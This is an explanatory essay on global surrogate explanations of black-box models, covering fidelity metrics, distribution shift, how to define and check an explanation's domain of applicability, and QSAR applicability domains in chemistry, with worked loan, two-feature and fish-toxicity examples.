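# Global surrogate explanations of black-box models: where they apply and whether they survive distribution shift

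## Global surrogates, fidelity and distribution shift

A global surrogate is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that imitates the outputs of a complex model and that people read as an explanation of it. The complex model is called a black box, sometimes because its owner keeps its workings secret, but more often because the workings are open to inspection but too complicated to follow, as in a neural network with millions of parameters. In either case, people can usually still run the model, which is all the method requires. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), for example, requires only the ability to run the model on a chosen input and observe the output.

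Their own example shows how a surrogate can be useful. Their random forest (a model that pools the votes of many decision trees) classified patients as high or low risk for type II diabetes, and they fitted a single readable tree to its outputs. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree oddly assigned low risk to those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as nail fungus, and high risk to the rest. A physician suggested that patients with such a diagnosis had seen a doctor in the past year, who may have started them on preventive care. A hospital that acted on the forest's output would have withdrawn that care from the people benefiting from it. The forest had the same pattern as the tree, but a ranking of the forest's most influential features had not revealed it.

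### Building a surrogate

Take a bank whose loan model turns forty facts about an applicant into "approve" or "refuse". An analyst first chooses some inputs, say 10,000 past applications, runs the loan model on each and records the output. She then fits a decision tree to those outputs, ignoring whether any applicant in fact repaid, and limits the tree to three leaves so that a person can hold it in mind:

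- income below £25,000: refuse
- income of £25,000 or more, and debt payments above 40% of income: refuse
- income of £25,000 or more, and debt payments of 40% of income or less: approve

Finally, she runs both models on 1,000 applications that she kept out of the fitting and counts how often their outputs agree. If they agree on 930, the tree has a fidelity of 93%. Course slides from Politecnico di Torino (2024) set out the same steps. In the slides, the inputs can be the black box's own training data or a new data set that reflects the same distribution, an important condition that is easy to miss.

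The method is about thirty years old. In the early 1990s, most techniques for turning a neural network into readable rules relied on the network's internals, and many required a special architecture or training procedure. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, which avoids these requirements by using the trained network only to label inputs. An ordinary tree learner runs short of data near the bottom of the tree, because every split divides the examples that remain. TREPAN instead generates new inputs that meet the conditions for reaching a given node and labels them with the network. In the published experiments, it based every split on at least 1,000 cases. To grow the tree where it helps most, TREPAN first expands the node with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at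 the node.

Craven and Shavlik tried this on four data sets and compared the results with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data.

| Data set | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree to network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
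| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

An algorithm that generates its own inputs needs a policy for choosing them. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, considers two. Sampling the input space uniformly is reasonable if the tree should be equally faithful everywhere. But for many problems no concise tree of that kind may exist, so TREPAN concentrates on the regions where real examples are likely to fall. This seems sensible, but it means the designer accepts before any testing that the tree may be less faithful where real examples are sparse.

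By default, TREPAN draws each feature's value separately from that feature's own distribution. This ignores dependencies among features, so in medical data, for example, it will produce some pregnant male patients. Craven partly corrects this by re-estimating the distributions at nodes further down the tree.

Bastani and colleagues similarly model the inputs with a mixture of Gaussian distributions and draw new points from it. They prove that, as the number of samples grows, their tree converges to the tree that the same greedy procedure would build with unlimited samples. The theorem does not bound the distance between the unlimited-sample tree and the black box, and it establishes convergence only on inputs drawn from the fitted mixture.

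Related work has gone by other names, including Breiman and Shang's "born again" trees (1996) and the model compression of Bucilua and colleagues (2006). Engineers now speak of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". Students save memory and processing time, but a student can serve as an explanation only if a person can follow it. Páez points out in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that some students are still black boxes.

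### Fidelity and accuracy

Write f for the black box and g for the surrogate. When the outputs are classes, fidelity is the share of test inputs on which g(x) = f(x), the formula that *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) uses for a three-level tree. When the outputs are numbers, the usual measures are the mean squared difference between g(x) and f(x), and R²:

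R² = 1 − Σ(g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))² / Σ(f(xᵢ) − m)²

Here m is the mean of the black box's outputs on the test inputs. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and an R² of 0 means the surrogate does no better than always giving m. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, recommends the measure in *Annexe 3* of its guidance on explaining AI decisions. R² depends on how varied the test inputs are. If the mean squared difference is 4 and the black box's outputs have a variance of 100, R² is 0.96. On a more uniform population, where the outputs have a variance of 10, the same mean squared difference gives an R² of 0.6.

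Fidelity compares a surrogate's predictions with the black box's, and none of these formulas uses the true outcomes. A surrogate's fidelity can therefore be higher or lower than its accuracy, which compares its predictions with those outcomes. In the promoter data above, the extracted tree matched the correct class (87.6%) more often than it matched the network (85.7%). Bastani and colleagues report the opposite case. A forest that predicted students' grades had a mean squared error of 4.47 against the real grades, while the tree they extracted had an error of 0.40 against the forest. The tree closely copies a mediocre predictor, as it should, because its purpose is to show what the forest does.

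Overall agreement can also overstate a surrogate's fidelity. *DeforestVis* (2023), which presents a tool for building surrogates out of one-question trees, warns that this measure may be inadequate when classes are unbalanced or some errors matter more than others. Suppose a fraud model flags 2% of payments. A single-leaf tree that never flags a payment would agree with it 98% of the time but miss every payment it flags. Bastani and colleagues therefore have good reason to report the F1 score for two-class problems, since this tree would score zero. The F1 score combines the share of the surrogate's flags that the black box also makes with the share of the black box's flags that the surrogate catches.

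Readers usually want a surrogate to answer questions about the model, such as whether it rates smokers over 41 as high risk. Fidelity is a proxy for getting those answers right, and people seldom check the answers themselves. Bastani and colleagues checked them for four questions about the diabetes forest. Their tree matched the forest's behaviour on all four, and a rival list of rules matched on three. Checking answers directly is the right approach, but four questions is a tiny sample, and the check used the same modelled distribution of patients that had produced the tree.

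Researchers have not agreed on how much fidelity is enough, or on how to measure it. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, sorted the metrics from 362 publications on evaluating explanations into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use.

### Local surrogates

It is hard for a short tree to match a large model everywhere. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) argues that if the black box computes a complicated function, a description of its behaviour everywhere may have to be just as complicated, which would make it useless as an explanation. The common alternative is a local surrogate, a simple model fitted to the black box's outputs only near one input. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) illustrates the advantage with a curved boundary between two classes. A straight line cannot follow the whole boundary, but it can closely follow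 a short stretch of it.

The dominant local methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many random variations of the input, runs the black box on them and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results, giving the most weight to the variations nearest the original input. SHAP produces an attribution, a measure of how much each feature contributed to the output, by averaging the change in the output when that feature is added to each possible combination of the others.

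A local surrogate's fidelity is measured over a neighbourhood of the input. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses 50,000 synthetic points inside a fixed radius. The ICO notes that there is still no clear way to define this neighbourhood for LIME, and that small changes in its scale can produce very different explanations. Páez sees this fragility as a reason to at least combine local methods with global ones. Seppäläinen and colleagues try to build a global explanation from local ones. They fit hundreds of local models, then select a few that together cover most of the data within a set error. They find that as few as five are enough for many problems.

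In practice, the test of a global surrogate covers one distribution of inputs, so someone still has to state where the explanation is supposed to hold, although the word "global" suggests otherwise. A local surrogate at least comes with a region, even if that region is poorly defined.

### When the inputs change

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to fit and test a model and those it receives later. Most of the literature concerns predictive models and classifies shifts by which probability changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the usual classification. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. In concept shift, that relation changes, as when a revised treatment protocol changes outcomes for the same kind of patient.

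This division applies differently to surrogates, because a surrogate is meant to match the black box's output, not the correct answer. As long as nobody alters the black box, its output for a given input is fixed, so fidelity can change only if the inputs do. A new treatment protocol may make both the black box and the surrogate much less accurate without changing the fidelity between them. The counterpart of concept shift is retraining the black box. When the bank updates its loan model, the same applications get different outputs, and the old tree describes a model that is no longer in use.

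The mildest such change is in how often each kind of input appears. Suppose that 60 of the 70 disagreements in the loan example fell among the 100 self-employed applicants and the other 10 among the 900 employees. Fidelity is then 40% for the first group and about 99% for the second. If the bank opens in a town where half the applicants are self-employed, and the applicants within each group are like those in the test, overall fidelity drops from 93% to about 69%, even though neither model has changed. An analyst who had broken down her test results by employment could have predicted this drop. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) uses the term subpopulation shift for changes that leave some groups over- or under-represented.

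Real data shift in less obvious ways. Bastani and colleagues compared patients from two healthcare providers and found that the providers recorded similar conditions differently. At the first, 30% of patients had the code for "unspecified" high blood fats and 2% had the code for "mixed"; at the second, the figures were 18% and 19%. One in ten patients at the second provider were diagnosed with impaired fasting glucose, compared with one in a hundred at the first. The diagnosis never appeared in the trees extracted for the first provider, so if that provider's forest uses it, the surrogate does not show this.

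Correlations between features can also change. In the standard example, a classifier that separates cows from camels by the background, grass or sand, fails on a cow at the beach. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a measured case from a widely used set of celebrity photographs. The set contains very few blond men, and models trained on it to recognise blond hair typically learn to use gender. A surrogate can make the same kind of mistake about the model it imitates. Bastani and colleagues also fitted a tree to a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The simulation always began from a similar position, so the cart's position and velocity were highly correlated and the controller could use either. On data like that, a tree that splits on position and a tree that splits on velocity might both match a controller that uses only one of them, and more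 test runs from the same starting point would not tell them apart. Routine checks of the data may also miss the change. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) constructs a case in which the distribution of each individual feature stays exactly the same while the dependence between features changes.

A deployed model may also receive inputs that are out of distribution, meaning that they were absent from the fitting and test data or very rare there. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. A surrogate will still produce an output for such inputs. The loan tree puts an income of £30,000 and an income of £30 million in the same leaf if the debt ratios match, but the loan model may or may not treat them alike.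 Breaking down the test results, the earlier remedy, does not help here because there are few or no results for these inputs. They are also a problem for the theory of shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of concept shift is not well defined when the old and new data do not cover the same range of inputs.

Adversarial inputs differ from all of these because someone looks for them, deliberately altering an input, often too slightly to notice, to make a model produce a wrong or unwanted output. Average agreement between the surrogate and the black box is a poor guide to such cases, since an attacker needs only one input on which the two disagree. The relevant measure is worst-case fidelity, the agreement at the point in a region where the two differ most, and a random test sample can easily miss that point.

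The analyst at the bank has a three-leaf tree that agrees with the loan model on an estimated 93% of applications like those of past customers. In later years, the bank will run the loan model on other people, some of whom will try to get around it. What can she infer from the tree about what the loan model will do then?

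## What the domain of an explanation must specify and contain

She can infer very little from the 93% alone, and a score of 100% would not change that. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example in which every input has two features, x1 and x2, that are perfectly correlated in the available data. In the simplest case they are always equal. The correct answer is "yes" when x1 ≥ 0. The black box has learned to output "yes" when x2 ≥ 0, while the surrogate outputs "yes" when x1 ≥ 0. Because the features are equal, the two models agree on every input in the data, and fidelity is 100%.

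If the features instead vary independently and each is negative half the time, the models agree only when x1 and x2 fall on the same side of zero. Both are non-negative in 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of cases and both are negative in another 1/4, so fidelity drops to 50%, no better than random guessing.

The surrogate in this example happens to be the correct rule. If the right answer still depends on x1 after the change, the surrogate stays right on every input while the black box is wrong half the time. Anyone who read the surrogate as an explanation would conclude that the black box had learned the right rule and would work on new data. Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that many of the faults people hope to detect using explanations are of this kind. Users want to know whether a model will transfer from one hospital to another, or whether it relies on a relationship that may not last, such as a low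 risk of death from pneumonia among patients with asthma.

Strong correlation causes much the same trouble as perfect correlation. If x1 and x2 follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero with correlation r, the surrogate's fidelity is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is about 86% at r = 0.9 and 95.5% at r = 0.99. A surrogate that uses the wrong feature can therefore have a fidelity that most analysts would be happy to report.

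### What a fidelity score bounds

A score on test data does limit how badly a surrogate can do elsewhere, though often not by much. Let ε be the share of inputs from the test distribution p on which the surrogate and the black box disagree. Take a slice S of those inputs, such as the self-employed applicants, and let p(S) be its share of the total. The disagreements inside S cannot outnumber all the disagreements, so:

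disagreement within S = p(disagree and in S) / p(S) ≤ ε / p(S)

A surrogate with 99% fidelity can thus disagree with the model on every input in a slice that makes up 1% of inputs. In the loan example, ε is 7% and the self-employed are 10% of applicants, so the bound on disagreement among them is 70%. The actual figure was 60%, fairly close to the bound. The tree that never flags a payment as fraud reaches the bound exactly, since all its disagreements fall on the payments that the fraud model flags. An overall score is least informative about rare outputs, which people often want explained.

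A similar argument covers a new population. Let q be its distribution, and let d(x) be 1 where the two models disagree and 0 where they agree. Then:

disagreement under q = Σ q(x) d(x) = Σ (q(x)/p(x)) p(x) d(x) ≤ M ε

M is the largest value of q(x)/p(x), or how many times more common the most over-represented kind of input has become. In the new town, the self-employed go from 10% of applicants to 50%, so M is 5 and disagreement can be at most 35%. The actual disagreement was about 31%. If the mix of applicants within each group also changed, M would have to cover all forty facts about an applicant jointly, and nobody could estimate it well from 10,000 applications.

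Where p(x) is zero and q(x) is not, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound. This happens in the two-feature example, where the test data all lie on the line x1 = x2 and the new inputs, whose features are independent, almost never do. Zero disagreement on the test data therefore doesn't limit disagreement on the new inputs.

Both bounds use the true disagreement rate, which the analyst can only estimate from a sample. Suppose she tests n random inputs and finds no disagreement. If the true rate were ε, the chance of this would be (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 5% when ε ≈ 3/n, because ln 20 ≈ 3. A thousand tests with no disagreement therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3%. The surrogate could still disagree with the model on every applicant in a subgroup that makes up about three in a thousand.

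Sampling from the slice itself takes far fewer tests. To show that disagreement is below 10% on a slice that makes up 1% of inputs, she would need about 3,000 tests on random applications with no disagreement, and only about 30 of those applications would fall in the slice. If she sampled only from the slice, 30 tests with no disagreement would be enough. But she has to know which slice matters before she draws the sample, and she cannot learn that from the fidelity score.

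### Stating the domain

The domain of applicability of an explanation consists of the inputs, and the questions about them, for which its author claims that it holds within a stated error. Some definitions already build in part of this. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, define an explanation as a transparent model that approximates the black box with high fidelity on "a suitable region of the input space". Everything then depends on the word "suitable". For the loan tree, a usable statement might look like this:

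- **Inputs:** applications from employees, in the mix that the bank received last year, together with copies of them in which only the debt payments differ
- **Questions:** whether the model approves an application, and whether it would still do so if debt payments rose or fell by up to ten percentage points of income
- **Tolerated error:** disagreement on at most 5% of the applications and, counted separately, at most 5% of the altered copies
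- **Check:** 1,000 new applications and one altered copy of each, which the analyst drew after she had finished the tree

The first entry has to give the mix of inputs as well as their range. For example, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, describe the region in which a local surrogate holds as a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, so that anyone can check whether an input lies inside. They count the surrogate as faithful at a point if its output is within a set tolerance of the black box's, and in their experiments they require 99% of the box to be faithful, with 99% confidence. This statement is unusually complete, but the faithful 99% is a share of the box's volume, because they sample points uniformly. Real patients are not spread evenly over every combination of age and blood pressure, so, as with slices, they could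 all fall in the remaining 1%.

Analysts most often leave out the second entry. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, describe a customer refused by a credit model and a regulator examining the same model. The customer wants to know how she differs from similar customers whom the model accepted, while the regulator wants to know whether the model discriminates. These questions call for different inputs. Poyiadzi and colleagues compared six local methods and found that each samples the black box in a different place. For example, LIME draws points around the input itself, while GSLS draws them around the nearest input with the opposite output. When they ran LIME and a version of SHAP on one prediction of a random forest, the two explanations conflicted, and a user would have had no way to choose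 between them. They argue that the field has proposed solutions before defining the problem. This seems right, and global surrogates have the same difficulty on a larger scale.

For the last two entries, the check has to match the claim. Havasi and colleagues draw M random points from a proposed box and accept it only if the surrogate is faithful at every one. They set M to log δ / log ρ, rounded up, where ρ is the share of the box that must be faithful and δ is the tolerated chance of being wrong. When ρ is 99% and δ is 1%, this is the 3/n rule with a stricter confidence level, and M is 459.

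A record of the surrogate's use also needs a rule for inputs that the surrogate does not cover. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, propose a file that would accompany a black box throughout its life. The file would contain an interpretable surrogate and every recorded observation of the black box. It would also document what counts as an observation, when the surrogate does not cover an input, and how its keepers must update it. The surrogate must match the black box on every recorded observation, which is stricter than usual practice, but the proposal offers no guarantee for unobserved behaviour.

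Müller and colleagues built a surrogate for a small neural network that sorts abalone, a shellfish, into age classes. The surrogate is a set of boxes, each with a class label. If a new abalone falls outside every relevant box, or in one with the wrong label, an algorithm extends or rebuilds the boxes until they fit again. The surrogate therefore always agrees perfectly with the recorded observations, so this agreement doesn't measure how well it will handle the next abalone. The share of new observations that force a repair is a better guide, because it equals one minus the surrogate's fidelity on inputs it has not yet seen. Müller and colleagues list this rate as an optional diagnostic, but it should be compulsory.

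### Regions drawn around success

The analyst restricted her domain to employees because the tree matches the loan model far better on them than on the self-employed. This is certainly better than reporting 93% for everyone, but narrowing the domain far enough can make any surrogate look faithful. For example, a tree that refuses every applicant has perfect fidelity on the domain "applicants whom the loan model refuses".

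A surrogate can look faithful in a region by chance. Suppose that it disagrees with the black box on 10% of inputs everywhere, and that an analyst divides her test data into 100 regions with 30 inputs in each. The chance that a given region shows no disagreement is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so she should expect the surrogate to look flawless in about four regions. If she names those four as its domain, it will still disagree with the black box on 10% of inputs there. She can avoid this mistake by testing candidate regions on fresh data and allowing for the number of attempts. Havasi and colleagues' algorithm searches for a large box without known failures and tests it on new points. If the test fails, the algorithm searches again and applies a stricter test to the next candidate, which keeps the total chance of a false guarantee below 1%. They measured faithfulness of about 99.99% in the boxes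 that passed.

However, a region where the explanation holds can still leave out the cases the reader cares about, and fresh data cannot change that. The same is true of the region sought by Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, which is the largest cube centred on the input where fidelity stays above a threshold with high probability. Havasi and colleagues measured how much of the surrounding data their boxes contain, using artificial data with known clusters. The boxes for linear surrogates contained on average 82% of the cluster around the explained input with two features, and 53% with ten. The alternatives did worse, and a sphere around the input contained only 0.5% of the cluster. Larger boxes exist but are hard to find. Havasi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of model runs needed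 to find a box close in size to the largest one grows exponentially with the number of features. For 30 features, their formula gives about 155 million runs.

In the two-feature example, the largest reliable box around the input (1, 1) for the surrogate that tests x1 can cover the whole quarter of the plane where both features are non-negative, since both models output "yes" there. It cannot extend much below zero in either direction without including points where they disagree. The guarantee is sound, but the black-box model almost never outputs "no" inside the box, so the box contains almost nothing that could show why (1, 1) gets a "yes".

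The analyst should therefore first settle what she wants to explain, then list the inputs on which an answer would depend, and only then check how the surrogate performs on them. A search like the one Havasi and colleagues describe is useful at that last step. The surrogate can support the answer if the region the search returns includes the inputs on her list. Otherwise it has failed for that question, however large the region is. So restricting the loan tree to employees is acceptable when an employee asks about her refusal, but the tree can't explain a self-employed applicant's refusal, and the bank should tell him so.

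### The phenomenon and its contrasts

The domain must first include the phenomenon, the behaviour that the explanation is meant to account for. If the question is why the fraud model flags certain payments, the domain must include enough flagged payments to measure fidelity on that slice. A domain that follows the test distribution can easily include very few of them.

Explaining a refusal by the applicant's high debt payments implies that the model would have approved the same applicant with lower payments. The explanation therefore concerns two inputs, the actual application and an altered copy, and is true only if the black box gives them different outputs.

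In the two-feature example, both models output "no" for the input (−1, −1), which lies well inside the test distribution. Someone who reads the surrogate as an explanation will attribute this output to x1 and infer that it would have been "yes" if x1 had been 1. But at (1, −1) the black box still outputs "no", because it tests x2. The surrogate matches the black box's decision at (−1, −1) but gives the wrong reason for it, and the input that exposes this error has probability zero in the test distribution.

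When outputs are numbers, both inputs have to be in the domain because the surrogate's error at either one can distort the effect of a change. Suppose the loan model's risk score falls from 0.62 to 0.48 when an applicant's debt payments fall, while a surrogate's score falls from 0.60 to 0.51. The surrogate is off by 0.02 at the first input and 0.03 at the second, so it gives an effect of 0.09 instead of 0.14, an error of 0.05. The error in an effect can never exceed the sum of the errors at the two inputs, but if only the error at the first input is known, there is no limit on it. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove a general version. They take the surrogate's largest error over a set of small changes to each input and average it over the data. If this average is at most ε, the surrogate reproduces the effect of changing any one feature by a small amount to within 2ε on average. Ordinary fidelity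 does not guarantee this. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore train surrogates to keep the average low.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a bail classifier that used race and gender, then generated an explanation meant to match its outputs without mentioning either. The explanation relied on acceptable features, such as whether the defendant had been in jail or had missed a court date. Domain experts from law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier if they saw this explanation than if they saw the classifier's own rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can mislead in this way even with perfect fidelity, when the remaining features carry enough information to reconstruct the omitted ones. To find out whether race affects the output, an auditor would have to change a defendant's race, hold everything else fixed and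 run the classifier again. If race is correlated with other features in the data, many of these altered defendants will resemble nobody in the test set.

A statement of the domain should specify what changes in each contrast and what stays fixed. If x1 and x2 always move together, a contrast that changes only x1 may seem artificial. Perhaps "had x1 been higher" should mean that x2 would have been higher too, which would make the contrast (1, 1), where the surrogate is correct. This reading is natural for some purposes. A bank that wants to predict approvals among applicants with less debt can let everything else vary as it usually does. But an applicant deciding whether to pay off a loan needs to know what will happen if only her debt changes and her employment history stays the same.

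A more serious objection is that the black box itself may be unreliable outside the data. Many methods measure a feature's importance by shuffling its values among the inputs and measuring how much the model's predictions worsen. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows the problem with this when two features are correlated. The data lie close to the diagonal of a square, but the shuffled points fill the whole square, so much of the measurement takes place far from any training data. There, a random forest is a poor guide to the process that produced the data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) restricts the shuffling so that the new points stay close to the original distribution, and reports a dramatic improvement in finding the features that matter to the underlying process. On this view, requiring an explanation to cover contrasts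 outside the data means requiring it to explain noise.

The objection is sound when the aim is to learn about the process behind the data, as it is in both of these papers. An explanation of a black box aims to describe the model instead. If the loan model behaves erratically on applicants with low debt and a poor payment history, that is a fact about the model, and it will affect any such applicant. The objection does rule out impossible contrasts. Nobody without debts has debt payments of 20% of income, so an altered copy has to keep related facts consistent.

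Contrasts are also fairly quick to check. Testing whether the tree matches the model on an altered application takes one run of each, whereas testing whether the loan model is accurate on a new kind of applicant means waiting years to see who repays. The analyst can move the debt payments in her test applications across the 40% line, leave everything else unchanged, and count how often the tree and the model respond in the same way. A surrogate that relies on the wrong feature is likely to fail this test quickly. Havasi and colleagues tried a version of it on five small data sets. They built surrogates that gave no weight to one influential feature and measured how far the reliable box extended along that feature. The box was almost always large when the black box did not use the feature either, and much smaller when it did.

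### Explanations as answers to queries

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a formal framework that covers these cases. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the standard analysis of the time, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper argues that methods for explaining neural networks have a similar weakness, since many produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as a surrogate that answers a distribution of causal queries. A query can ask what the system outputs on a given input, or what it would output if someone set part of it to a certain value.

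An analyst has to declare three things: the distribution of queries μ, the set of explanations she is willing to consider, and a measure D of how far a surrogate's answer is from the system's. The risk of an explanation e is its average error:

L(e) = average over queries q drawn from μ of D(system's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Ordinary fidelity is a special case. If every query has the form "what is the output on x?", with x drawn from the test distribution, and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, then L(e) is one minus the fidelity. Questions about contrasts are also queries. So μ specifies much of the domain, including both the inputs and the questions, while D and L(e) measure the error. The framework treats the model and its input distribution together as the system to be explained. A bank that opens in a new town therefore has a new system to explain, even if it uses the same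 loan model.

The paper calls a task identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest risk. Many are not, including the two-feature task. Here are the outputs of the black box and of three rival rules on four inputs, of which only the first two can occur in the test data:

| Rule for "yes" | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box: x2 ≥ 0 | yes | no | no | yes |
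| x1 ≥ 0 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Both ≥ 0 | yes | no | no | no |
| At least one ≥ 0 | yes | no | yes | yes |

All three rivals fit the test data as well as the black box's own rule. The query (1, −1) eliminates two of them and (−1, 1) eliminates the third. A preference for simple rules would not have been enough, because "x1 ≥ 0" is as simple as "x2 ≥ 0".

The paper's example concerns the components inside a system. Two components, A and B, both copy a single input that is either 0 or 1, and the system outputs 1 if at least one component is 1. An explanation here is a choice of which components to keep while switching off the rest. Keeping A alone, B alone or both reproduces every output. If the analyst prefers the smallest explanation, A and B tie, and no preference that treats identical roles alike can choose between them. Forcing A to 1 makes the real system output 1 whatever the input,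 but the explanation that keeps only B predicts that the output will follow the input, which is wrong when the input is 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation that keeps only A in the same way. Only the explanation that keeps both components remains, and an analyst who preferred the smallest explanation would have rejected it.

Removing queries from a domain can enlarge the set of explanations that fit it perfectly but never shrinks that set. This is another reason not to restrict the domain to inputs on which the surrogate succeeds. An analyst who drops the inputs on which her tree fails raises its score, but she also loses queries that could have distinguished it from rival explanations, so she has weaker grounds for choosing it.

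Müller and colleagues face the same problem, since several surrogates can match every recorded output and still use different internal logic. They add LIME's attributions to the record and use them to restrict the features that each rule may use. This probably helps for the same reason as extra queries. LIME runs 5,000 varied inputs through the black box for each abalone, and these include combinations of features that the original data lack.

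*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not settle which queries to ask. It acknowledges that an analyst could choose a task on which her favoured explanation does best, and asks only that she report the choice. It also says its example was easy because the right interventions were known in advance, whereas finding them in a large network remains an open problem. If several explanations still fit equally well, it recommends reporting all of them.

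A richer set of queries may also leave no acceptable explanation. The paper defines residual risk as the lowest risk that any admissible explanation can achieve. For example, a three-leaf tree might agree with the loan model on 99% of ordinary applications from employees, but every three-leaf tree might have an error above 5% once the altered copies are included. The analyst would then have to allow more leaves, tolerate more error or withdraw the claim about what would have changed the decision.

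## Applicability domains in chemistry and the detection of inputs outside a domain

For about twenty years, regulators have asked chemists to state the domains of their quantitative structure–activity relationships (QSARs), which are models that estimate a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity to fish, from its structure. A surrogate predicts another model's outputs rather than the properties of chemicals, but someone still has to decide which new inputs to trust it on.

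### The OECD principle

In November 2004, the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for using QSARs in regulation. A model should have a defined endpoint (the property it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of fit and predictive power and, if possible, a mechanistic interpretation (OECD, 2004). The explanatory note on domains calls QSARs "reductionist models" that can give reliable predictions only for certain structures, physical and chemical properties, and mechanisms of action.

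Regulators need to know these limits because a prediction often takes the place of a test, so there may be no experiment to reveal an error. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of REACH, the European chemicals law that came into force in 2007. REACH allows QSAR predictions to be used where experimental data are lacking, provided the user can justify the model.

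The OECD (2007) guidance document defines the domain as the space of structures and responses in which a model "makes predictions with a given reliability", and illustrates it with alcohols. A straight line fitted to the narcotic effects of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol against molecular weight can predict the effect of pentanol, whose weight falls within their range. Methanol is lighter than all five and octanol is heavier, so both are outside the domain, although they belong to the same chemical family. Extrapolation within a family can fail, as in one series of aldehydes where the relation between toxicity and solubility in fat no longer holds beyond ten carbon atoms because the larger molecules act by a different mechanism.

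Many QSAR models still lack an explicit applicability domain. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models to Predict Thyroid Hormone* found none for 32 models, about 37% of those it covered. Regulators have become stricter. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) asks assessors to check each prediction as well as the model, because even a valid model can produce unacceptable predictions. Under the framework, assessors should normally disregard a prediction if the chemical is clearly outside the model's domain.

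### Ways to draw the boundary

The simplest method records the lowest and highest value of each descriptor (a numerical feature of a molecule) in the training set, and accepts any chemical whose values all fall within these ranges. The ranges form a box, most of which may contain no training data. If the training data in the two-feature example run along the diagonal from (−3, −3) to (3, 3), the box is the whole square between those corners, including (1, −1), where the surrogate and the black box disagree.

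A convex hull fits more tightly. In two dimensions, it is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the training points. For the diagonal data, the hull is just the line, so it leaves out (1, −1). But a hull can still contain empty regions, and it becomes slow to compute as the number of descriptors grows.

Other methods measure how far a new chemical is from the centre of the training set or from the few training chemicals nearest to it. These methods need a cut-off, and Sahigara and colleagues found no strict rules in the literature for choosing one. Distance also depends on how the chemist describes the molecules. A common measure, the Tanimoto coefficient, scores the overlap between the substructures of two molecules from 0 to 1. *GenoITS*, a tool for predicting damage to genes, uses a threshold of 0.528. The OECD guidance warns that two chemicals that score 0.8 with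 one list of substructures may not be similar when compared with a different list.

Density methods estimate how densely the training data cover each part of the space and accept only the well-covered parts. The resulting domain is smaller, but it can exclude gaps within the training data and follow an irregular outline.

### A leverage calculation

Leverage is a popular distance measure for regression models. For a model with one descriptor, the leverage of a chemical with descriptor value x is:

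h = 1/n + (x − m)² / (n s²)

Here n is the number of training chemicals, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the descriptor among them. The usual cut-off is three times the average leverage in the training set, or 3p/n, where p is the number of descriptors plus one.

The OECD guidance applies the rule to a model of toxicity to the fathead minnow, a small fish:

log LC50 = −0.723 log Kow − 2.159

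LC50 is the concentration that kills half the fish, and log Kow measures how much more readily a chemical dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. With 86 training chemicals and one descriptor, the leverage cut-off is 3 × 2/86, or about 0.07. Suppose the mean log Kow is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1, figures chosen for easy arithmetic. A chemical with a log Kow of 4 then has a leverage of (1 + 1.5²)/86 = 0.038 and is inside the domain. One with a log Kow of 5.5 has a leverage of (1 + 3²)/86 = 0.116 and is outside.

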